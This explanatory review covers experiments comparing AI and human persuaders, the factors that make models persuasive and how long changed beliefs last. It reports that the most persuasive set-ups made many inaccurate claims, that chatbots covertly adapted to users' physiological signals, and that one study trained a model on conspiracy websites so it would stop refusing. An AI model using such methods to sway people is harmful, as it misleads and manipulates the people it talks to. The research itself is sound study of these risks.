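The 43 debaters who returned for coaching spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

Coaching led the debaters to write 19% longer messages and make 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards. (The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it uses only the AI's results from the first experiment, where the AI did somewhat better than its overall average.) The coached debaters matched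 the AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. Eight hours is a short time to change habits built up over years of competition, so longer training could help more.

Group averages could also hide a few exceptional persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, which gave 318 estimates for 275 people because the coached debaters counted twice. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9 in those experiments.

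This result needs care because each person's estimate rests on few conversations, about 8 for a random crowd worker and 18 for an elite debater. To avoid mistaking luck for talent, the researchers pulled each estimate towards the average of that person's group, which also makes exceptional scores less likely. When they repeated the analysis without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 estimates would have been significantly above it by chance. There is therefore no good evidence that anyone in the experiments was more persuasive than the AI, although one or two people might have been.

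### Real donations

A persuader who changes people's attitudes may still fail to get them to act. In one experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. The models that beat the debaters used a similar strategy, so they might have lost if the contest had measured behaviour instead.

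For the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.6 different instructions, telling it to present concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

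People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 14.7 pence, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Compared with the canvassers, Claude increased the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points and the average donation among those who gave by 12.9 pence. Participants rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, though people who had just given money may have judged the whole conversation more kindly.

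The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as professionals. This ratio is less certain than the difference between them, because the control group had only 341 people and the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The first version of the study reported that Claude led by 10.8 pence and was nearly three times as effective. These older figures still circulate, for example in Clark's AI newsletter (*Import AI 462*).

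Linch thinks even the weaker form of the claim is overstated, because giving away part of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary donations. This objection is reasonable, since the participants had only just received the money and could lose no more than £1. The experiment does show that the AI's advantage extends beyond questionnaire answers, but it doesn't show whether Claude would raise three times as much from people deciding whether to give £10 a month.

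### What the expert experiments leave untested

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge several other limits, including that all the conversations were in text. People might do better in speech or face to face, where rapport and reputation count for more. The researchers doubt that this would change much, because earlier studies found political messages only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. But a recorded video is a poor substitute for meeting someone, so those studies don't settle the question.

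The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and none were experienced salespeople or negotiators. The block on copying and pasting prevented the persuaders from using answers prepared in advance, which a professional campaigner working by text message would normally have.

Many volunteers took part several times, but the AI also led in their first sessions, so repeated participation does not explain its lead. Most of the effect on attitudes had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, so the head-to-head results do not show lasting influence.

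### How far the record supports a trend

Two writers who reviewed this evidence in late 2026 drew different conclusions. Tadepalli concludes that AI matched ordinary people a couple of years ago and now outperforms the best available experts, at least in experiments. Linch puts AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional, but is rating a much broader skill and gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to achieve in the world than to contrived experiments. Tadepalli also finds no sign of AI persuasion in elections. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues are strong enough to rank the AI above the median professional in text conversations with willing strangers, but not in persuasion generally.

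AI models have probably become more persuasive. Anthropic found that newer models were more persuasive when all of them did the same task, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models they tested, was consistently the most persuasive. It is much harder to say how fast models have improved, because between 2024 and 2026 researchers switched from short written arguments to long conversations, gave the models better instructions and recruited stronger human opponents. Better instructions and longer conversations would have increased the AI's measured lead even if the models had stayed the same, and stronger opponents would have reduced it. The results below therefore can't be combined into a single trend.

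| Model and year of release | Experiment | Comparator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2020–2025 | Hölbling and colleagues, seven studies pooled | Mostly human-written messages and crowd workers | No consistent difference |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Salvi and colleagues | Crowd workers in debates | AI ahead when it had personal information; no clear difference without it |
| Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | Anthropic | Arguments by crowd workers | No clear difference |
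| GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI's forum test, reported by Linch | Replies by forum members | About the 78th percentile |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Liu and colleagues | Crowd workers paid to persuade | AI ahead by 7.6 points |
| DeepSeek v3, 2024 | Liu and colleagues | The same crowd workers | No clear difference overall; AI ahead when arguing for wrong answers |
| Chatbots in the 2024 US election | Lin and colleagues, reported by Waldron | Advertisements from earlier elections | Effect on Trump voters about four times as large |
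| Seven leading models, results published in 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Campaign advertisements | AI ahead |
| Six models, 2024–2026 | Hackenburg and colleagues, attitudes | Random crowd workers, tournament winners, canvassers and elite debaters | AI ahead by 8.2, 5.6, 5.9 and 4.6 points respectively |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Professional canvassers | AI ahead by 14.7 pence out of £1 |

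## What makes a model more persuasive

The head-to-head experiments differ too much for their results to form a trend, but the causes of persuasiveness can also help us judge whether it will keep rising. If it depended mainly on model size, it would grow as developers built larger models, and the richest developers would have the most persuasive ones. If it depended instead on instructions or cheap extra training, it could jump at any time, and small groups might match the leading companies.

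Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test of these possibilities, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. The study involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the model, its extra training, its instructions and whether it had personal information about the participant, to estimate how much each contributed. The table shows each gain they measured alongside the persuasive effect without the change, both in percentage points.

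| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute of the leading models | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| A hundred times the compute | 10.6 | 3.2 (predicted) |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same method, leading companies' models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
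| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

### Size and post-training

The researchers measured size by compute, the number of calculations used in a model's initial training. Their largest model, Grok-3, used an estimated 64,000 times as much compute as their smallest. Persuasiveness rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase added 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13) and each doubling added about half a point. At that rate, doubling the leading models' effect from 10.6 to 21.2 points would take nearly five million times as much compute. The trend is not reliable that far beyond the data, but it shows that size alone is likely to add little.

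The pattern was clearest among open models to which the researchers had given identical post-training. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, both of which were probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it also beat the August 2024 version, which was probably the same size, by 3.5 points. That is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. Something in the newer post-training mattered, but outsiders can't tell what because OpenAI's methods are not public.

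The researchers also tried two methods of their own. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. It added only 0.3 points, which could be chance. The second used a reward model, a separate AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one to send.

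This second method raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size run on a laptop, so a group with little money could build a model that is nearly as persuasive as the previous year's best and lacks the safeguards of a commercial service. The gain was much smaller for the leading companies' models, possibly because their drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose between.

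### Instructions and personal information

Each model received one of eight sets of instructions, most of them based on theories of persuasion. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best. The effect was 27% larger than that of simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best instructions added 1.4 points. Two well-known techniques did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views at length. Campaigners use deep canvassing because it has worked in door-to-door campaigns, so the best strategy for a model may differ from the best strategy for a person.

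Personal information mattered much less than many people had feared. The researchers put participants' starting attitudes and reasons into the model's instructions, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal details, and gave those details to the reward model. None of these methods added more than one point. This fits the corrected result of Salvi and colleagues, who could not show that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. But these experiments tested conversations, where a model can also respond to what the person tells it. A profile might matter more in an advertisement or a letter, where the reader cannot reply.

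A newer kind of personalisation uses signals from the body. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), chatbots adapted to participants' physiological responses, at first without telling them. People rated the hidden adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale, and their attitudes moved 0.57 scale points further towards its position. The interval for attitudes ran from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be close to zero. If larger experiments find the same, reacting to a listener from moment to moment may be more useful for persuasion than knowing their age and party.

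### The claim-density account

When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues proposed that the number of such claims in a conversation, which they called claim density, explains much of what makes AI persuasive. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The reward model also made the open models more persuasive and added about one claim per conversation. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between all the experimental conditions, and 75% of those between conditions that used the leading companies' models.

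Many of these claims were wrong. An AI fact-checker with web search, whose scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, examined 466,769 claims and rated 81% as more accurate than not. The share was lower in the most persuasive set-ups. For GPT-4o (March 2025), it fell from 78% to 62% when the model was told to use facts. The newer post-training that made GPT-4o much more persuasive also cut its share of accurate claims by about 13 points.

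The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they expected to persuade most, based on the model, training, instructions and personal information used. These had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The AI made 22 claims per conversation, about four times the average, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

Making false claims does not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and became no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that took part in the research, suggests instead in *How do AI models persuade?* that inaccurate claims appear because a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and falls back on weaker material.

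In the later experiments against expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Training a model on how far people change their minds would therefore do almost nothing to reward accuracy, so a developer would have to reward it separately.

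### Holding AI to human speed and length

If AI wins by supplying more claims, slowing it down should remove its lead. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning some participants to an AI that had to write like an elite debater. Software delayed its replies by about 92 seconds on average. Length was harder to control because models only loosely followed a word limit, so the researchers reset the requested length each day:

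`requested length = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)`

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already collected. If the target is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 halfway through, it is asked for (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words per message in the remaining half.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
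|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |

The restrictions cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and removed its entire lead over the coached debaters, who were among the best in the world. Per word, then, the models were about as persuasive as the debaters, and their advantage came from how much they could write in the time.

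Because the assignment was random, the restrictions must have caused the loss of persuasiveness, but the experiment can't show which part of them was responsible. Shorter messages contain fewer claims and leave less room for explanation and examples, and people who wait a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest. Participants' ratings suggest that information was the main loss. Their scores for the strength of the AI's arguments and for how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their scores for enjoyment and for feeling understood by the AI fell by six or seven. The smaller drops could also have contributed to the loss of persuasiveness.

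The rest of the evidence for claim density is correlational. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in average effect. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. But persuaders who make many claims may also know the subject better or organise their case more clearly, and the analysis cannot rule out these explanations. A more decisive experiment would hold length and speed constant and randomly vary only the number of claims.

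Even if claims are the cause, the data fit three explanations of how they work. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents, which would be the most worrying explanation because it would reward padding.

### Comparing individual models

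The expert experiments come closest to measuring a trend over time with a single test, because models from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 argued for the same ten policy stances under the same instructions. In Clark's account, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 were at the top, ahead of the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Release date was a poor guide to rank, since Opus 4.1 came out in 2025 and ranked above GPT-5.4, which came out in 2026. A developer's post-training choices may matter more than a few months of general progress, as they did for the two versions of GPT-4o.

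The average effects show no steep rise either. The AI's effect was 13.9 points in the first two attitude experiments, where the typical conversation took place around November 2025. It was about 13 points across all three experiments, so it was probably lower in the third, which ran around April 2026. Differences in the participants and the mix of models could hide some improvement, but a rapid rise should still have been visible.

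A comparison with the earlier *Science* experiments gives a similar result. In those experiments, GPT-4o (March 2025) had an effect of 11.8 points, averaged over all eight sets of instructions. The later figure of 13.9 points comes from models that all had the best instructions. Those instructions had raised the effect by 2.3 points over the simple version, so they could account for most or all of the 2.1-point difference, though the two studies also used different issues.

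Differences between models of the same generation are hard to measure. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared models including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, Claude's persuasion rate was 20.3 percentage points above GPT 5.2's, with an interval from 5.3 to 35.4. But the study made many such comparisons, so a few large gaps would be expected by chance, and correcting for this raised the p-value from 0.008 to 0.144. In another condition, Claude was 4.4 points behind. Ranking models reliably, or detecting a modest improvement from one generation to the next, would take much larger samples.

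### Reinforcement learning for persuasion

Reinforcement learning scores many of a model's responses and makes the model more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The *Science* experiments used a reward model to choose between replies, without changing the model that wrote them. Full reinforcement learning might therefore increase persuasiveness further.

Cheng and You trained a Llama model with three billion parameters, small even for an open model, to argue with another Llama model. Its reward was the score of the listener's final stance minus the score expected without any argument. After training, it achieved gains comparable to those of much larger models, and the improvement carried over to other types of listeners. But every listener was a model, so a persuader trained this way may learn what persuades language models in general, which could include habits that would annoy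 or bore a person. Training on people directly would be slow and expensive, since each reward would require someone to sit through a conversation.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which human readers judged the results of training a small Llama model in three stages. The researchers first trained the model on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing requests to persuade. They then fine-tuned it on arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study. Finally, they used preference optimisation, a method related to reinforcement learning, which trains a model on pairs of arguments to favour the more persuasive one. In the experiment, 835 American participants read texts on ten political questions.

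Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy training alone, and preference optimisation added only 0.03, which was not significant. This is nearly the opposite of the *Science* result, in which imitation had no effect and choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness helped. The different starting points may explain part of the conflict, because a model just trained on conspiracy websites has more to learn from good arguments than one already trained for conversation.

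The preference data were also weak. Dalmiere and colleagues labelled an argument as more persuasive when its reader had moved at least two or three points further than the reader of another argument for the same claim. Such a difference may reflect the readers more than the arguments. The experiment may also have been insensitive to persuasive effects, because even GPT-4's personalised texts moved people no more than a neutral text did. The small gain from preference optimisation is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning does little to make models more persuasive.

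None of these projects trained a leading model at full scale on real people's reactions, so tests of ordinary models may understate how persuasive a model a determined developer could build. The largest gap in the evidence about future persuasiveness is how much such training would add.

### Is text conversation close to its limit?

Persuasiveness may plateau partly because people can read only so much in a conversation. An unrestricted AI that sends six messages of 294 words gives its partner nearly 1,800 words to read in about fourteen minutes, and the partner also has to think and type in that time. The AI already replies in under a second, so replying faster can't make it much more persuasive.

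Adding more claims would probably bring diminishing returns. In the expert experiments, persuasion increased with the logarithm of the number of claims. If the fall from 37 claims to 12 explains the whole 4.2-point loss in the restricted AI, each doubling of claims adds about 2.6 points. Gaining another 2.6 points would then take about 74 claims in a conversation, or more than five a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a rapid stream of claims may leave people unable to tell which ones matter.

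Some theories of communication imply hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. On this account, people hold their views partly for reasons that arguments don't affect, such as party loyalty or personal experience, and the remaining gains would come from choosing better arguments. The restricted AI tied with the debaters, which suggests that models had no great lead in choosing arguments. The most persuasive set-ups in the *Science* experiments also had a larger effect (15.9 points) than the later models had on average (13.9 points), although the two figures come from different issues.

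This forecast is reasonable for a single text conversation between strangers, where I expect slow gains unless someone finds a much better training method.

 It says much less about other settings.

Voice is one possible factor in how persuasive a model is. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people held spoken conversations of several turns with a model and rated an issue from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). Compared with a control group, a model arguing for "not far enough" moved opinion 0.96 points in its direction, and one arguing for "too far" moved it 0.38 points. On a 0–100 scale, these shifts would be roughly 10 and 4 points, within the range of the text experiments. Speech may even put AI at a disadvantage when it competes with people. Listening to 294 words takes longer than glancing over them, so a spoken conversation would impose some of the same limits that erased the AI's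 lead over the debaters. Tone of voice could make up for that, but a comparison with a control group can't show whether it does.

If each conversation builds on the last, repeated contact could have a much larger total effect than any single conversation. But it could also make a model less persuasive. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over paid human persuaders shrank over ten questions, apparently because people noticed it giving bad advice. However, Claude had to argue for wrong answers about half the time. An assistant that is right about almost everything would give its users few reasons to doubt it on the one subject where it was steering them toward a view.

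Long relationships are the least studied setting. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. An AI that someone has confided in every day for a year could have the same advantage, but an experiment that pairs strangers for fourteen minutes cannot measure it.

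## How long changed beliefs last

Nearly all the effects described so far come from ratings people gave within minutes of a conversation. Someone trying to sway an election needs the change to last until polling day, while a fraudster needs it only until the victim sends the money. Follow-up studies have found results ranging from almost no fading after two months to most of the effect disappearing within one month.

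### Measuring what remains

To measure durability, researchers contact participants again weeks or months later and repeat the original questions. They also need new answers from the control group, because the news may have changed everyone's opinion. Suppose the AI group finished 10 points ahead of the control group after the conversation and is 4 points ahead a month later. The share of the effect retained is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, even if both groups' opinions have changed since the conversation.

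Some participants do not answer the second time, a problem called attrition. If people who still agree with the AI are more likely to return than people who have gone back to their original opinion, the effect will look more durable than it is. To guard against this, researchers can recalculate the immediate effect using only the people who returned, so that both figures cover the same group. A stricter approach is to assume that everyone who did not return went back to their original opinion.

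Faded effects are also hard to detect. Detecting an effect a third as large with the same confidence takes about nine times as many participants, and follow-ups have fewer participants than the original experiments. If researchers find no effect months later, it may be gone, or the study may have been too small to detect it.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The most durable effect came from conversations about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute the theory over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes on average,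 while a control group discussed a neutral topic. In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who heard the case against their theory and by 1% in the control group. The difference between the groups was 16.8 points on the 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7) in that experiment and 12.3 points in a second.

The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. At two months, the estimated change was 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original belief, the estimated effect would still be 12.7 points.

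*Science*, which published the study, has since warned readers about errors in it. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis code applied different screening rules from those described in the article, and that a mistake in merging code added extra rows to the public data set. Costello and his co-authors report that a corrected analysis gives results of similar size and the same statistical significance. The journal was still evaluating these results when it issued the notice. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

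The immediate fall in belief therefore looks secure. There is less evidence that it lasts, because testing this requires following people for weeks. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a study that also found a durable reduction. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study.

### Policies and candidates after one month

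Changes in opinions about policy faded much faster. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again one month after the first of their *Science* experiments. They found that 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained for participants' first conversation and 42% for their second.

Lin and colleagues followed up their US election experiment more than a month later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, reports that roughly a third of the effect remained, and treats this as an answer to critics who suspected the shifts were too volatile to matter.

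That figure depends on an unusual method. Lin and colleagues measured how well each person's change during the conversation predicted the same person's change by the follow-up, rather than comparing the groups. The estimate was 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44). If two people started at the same rating and one moved 10 points further during the conversation, that person was on average still 3.4 points further along a month later. If the 16% who did not return had gone back to their original opinions, the estimate would be 0.25.

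This method can detect smaller effects than a comparison of groups, but noise can look like persuasion. Someone who carelessly gives too low a rating at the start will probably give a normal one after the conversation and another a month later, which looks like a lasting change. Adjusting for the first rating, as Lin and colleagues did, removes only part of this problem. When they compared the groups directly, the estimated share of the effect that remained was 26%, not significantly different from zero. On a separate question, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot still put their chance of voting for her 3 points higher than the other group did, but there was no such difference for Trump. A third is a plausible estimate of what remained, but this experiment alone doesn't establish it.

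### Ten months after the expert experiments

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote to everyone who had taken part in their experiments against expert persuaders. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants rated their policy stances again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). The table gives effects in percentage points, and both columns cover only the conversations of people who returned.

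| | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up (95% confidence interval) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

At the follow-up, the AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (0.5 to 2.4), whose effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human were equally likely to return, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers adjusted for who had dropped out. However, the researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, so they had more freedom in how to analyse it than in the main experiments.

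The researchers argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as politeness, since few people would remember what a stranger had wanted them to say. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but some of the 11 points that disappeared could still have been due to politeness.

They had also thought the AI's effect might fade faster than the humans', because long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of objections, and attitudes formed without much scrutiny tend to be less stable. The results show no sign of this, but the human estimate is too imprecise to show whose effect lasts longer. The upper end of that estimate's interval would mean that human persuaders retained about a quarter of their effect.

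In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. In the first round, people who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more than people who had talked to a canvasser. In the second, the difference was 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so at most about a third of the AI's initial lead could have lasted. Even if its effect on people fades, persuasion can have a lasting result when it leads directly to an irreversible act, as it did with the first donations, which the charity kept.

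### One rate of decay does not fit

The simplest model of a fading effect assumes that it halves in each equal stretch of time:

`E(t) = E₀ × 2^(−t/h)`

Here E₀ is the immediate effect, t is the time in months and h is the half-life. In the expert experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points in ten months, a factor of about 6.8. That is log₂ 6.8 ≈ 2.76 halvings, so the half-life is 10 ÷ 2.76 ≈ 3.6 months. After one month, 2^(−1/3.6), or about 83%, of the effect should remain.

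The one-month follow-up of the *Science* experiments found half of that or less. Uncertainty about the later measurement cannot explain the gap. Even if the effect after ten months were only 0.4 points, the bottom of the interval, its half-life would be two months and 71% would remain after one month. Conversely, an effect that kept 39% of its size each month would fall from 12.9 points to about a thousandth of a point after ten months, far below the interval.

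One possible explanation is that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts. If 1.9 of the 12.9 points are permanent and the other 11 have a half-life of about 17 days, 5.0 points remain after one month. That is 39% of the original effect, in line with the *Science* result. This would happen if about one listener in seven kept the new opinion and the others drifted back, or if everyone forgot the details and kept a slight impression. Average effects can't distinguish between these possibilities. The good fit doesn't confirm the model either, because the model has three adjustable numbers and only three measurements to match.

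The two studies also differed in ways that could affect durability. The *Science* follow-up covered conversations with GPT-4o under a variety of instructions. The later experiments used several newer models, all told to argue with facts, on issues that champion debaters had chosen. If the effects of fact-heavy conversations last longer, much more than 42% of the later effect might have remained after one month, and it would have faded more slowly at first than the combined figures suggest. To measure how the effect fades, researchers would have to follow the same people at several points, such as a week, a month and ten months.

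### Advertising and canvassing

The effects of political persuasion often fade quickly. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomly varied when and how heavily television ads ran in different areas during a 2006 campaign for governor. The ads strongly affected voting preferences, but only briefly. An AI conversation that keeps a third of its effect for a month would be durable by comparison, although it also takes far more of a voter's attention than a television ad.

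In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla found that door-to-door canvassers' conversations with Florida voters reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and the canvassers encouraged voters to see things from another person's perspective.

The human persuaders in the expert experiments, who included professional canvassers, had a far smaller lasting effect. But they were typing to strangers about policies, and most of their follow-ups came much later than three months. The results therefore don't show that an AI's influence would outlast that of a good canvasser talking to people in person.

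Researchers choose instructions for AI persuaders by their immediate effect, which is a weakness because a strategy that moves people less at first could still have a larger effect after three months. Deep canvassing, for example, persuaded people less than facts did when models used it, but the experiment measured this within minutes.

### Why a corrected belief may hold

Conspiracy beliefs stayed lower for two months, while policy opinions lost more than half of their shift within one month. The subject matter may explain some of this difference. A conspiracy theory makes claims about what happened, and a person who learns that a key piece of evidence is wrong has little reason to trust it again. A policy opinion also depends on values, party loyalty and friends' views. A short conversation doesn't change these, and they can return the person to their earlier opinion. The conspiracy conversations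 also addressed the participants' own stated reasons, whereas the policy persuaders argued for a stance the researchers had assigned.

Facts seem to cause the initial fall in conspiracy belief. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The AI still reduced belief when the researchers told people that it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. Only telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning reduced the effect substantially. Belief also fell when the statement that participants rated left out the specific evidence they had cited, so they had done more than concede a detail. But these experiments measured belief immediately afterwards, and something other than facts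 may keep it from returning.

The effects of ordinary fact-checks can fade quickly. A 2023 article on eight experiments during the 2020 US election, with 17,629 participants, reported that fact-checks kept 66% of their effect on beliefs after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these figures to 48.9% and 34.3%, and the second is not distinguishable from zero. Of the six corrections tracked for more than two weeks, only one still had a detectable effect. The effects of these fact-checks faded at least as fast as changes in policy opinions after a conversation with GPT-4o.

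Corrections may last longer when they contain more evidence. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) tested a large volume of accurate, balanced information about American elections. Republicans became durably more confident that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free from widespread fraud, a belief that earlier factual treatments had failed to change. But volume alone isn't enough, because the AI persuaders in the expert experiments made about 37 factual claims per conversation and most of their effect still disappeared. The corrections that lasted gave a lot of evidence on a question that has a factual answer.

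People may also learn a general caution that lasts longer than any particular fact. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Americans with conspiratorial views about an assassination attempt on Donald Trump discussed them with an AI. Two months later, after a second attempt, they were half as likely as control participants to believe conspiracy theories about the new event, which the conversations could not have covered. An analysis of the transcripts attributed the original fall in belief to critical thinking and caution as well as to factual rebuttals. *Just the Facts* puts much more weight on evidence. Both could be right if evidence changes the original belief and caution carries over to later ones.

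### Repeated conversations

These follow-ups measured what remained of short, isolated conversations, but people who use a chatbot regularly may have hundreds with it. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. If each conversation left 1.9 points of lasting change and these changes added up, ten conversations would move someone by 19 points. If later conversations only restored what the first had achieved, the lasting change after ten would still be 1.9 points, and a persuader would have to keep repeating the conversations to hold opinion near its peak.

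Repetition can also make a persuader less effective, as Claude's shrinking lead in the quiz experiment suggests, but the lead shrank within a single session, not over weeks of contact.

Researchers have begun testing the effects of daily conversations with AI, though not yet on political persuasion. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes an experiment, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which people talked to an AI every day for a month. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations and studied whether they came to prefer confiding in an AI over a person. In the same researchers' earlier experiments, sharing emotions with an AI once made people more likely to choose an AI the next time. Such a preference would give a persuasive model more opportunities to change people's opinions on other subjects, though it is not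 itself a change in those opinions.

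## How task horizons are measured and how fast they have grown

METR measures the difficulty of autonomous tasks by how long they take human experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave two reasons for this choice. Agents seemed to fail mainly because they couldn't string many steps together, and less often because they lacked the skill for a single step. The time experts took also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

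### From timed experts to a curve

METR starts with a suite of tasks. Version 1.1, which it used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier or speeding up research code. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR then pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes nine, the ordinary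 average is five hours but the geometric mean is three. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

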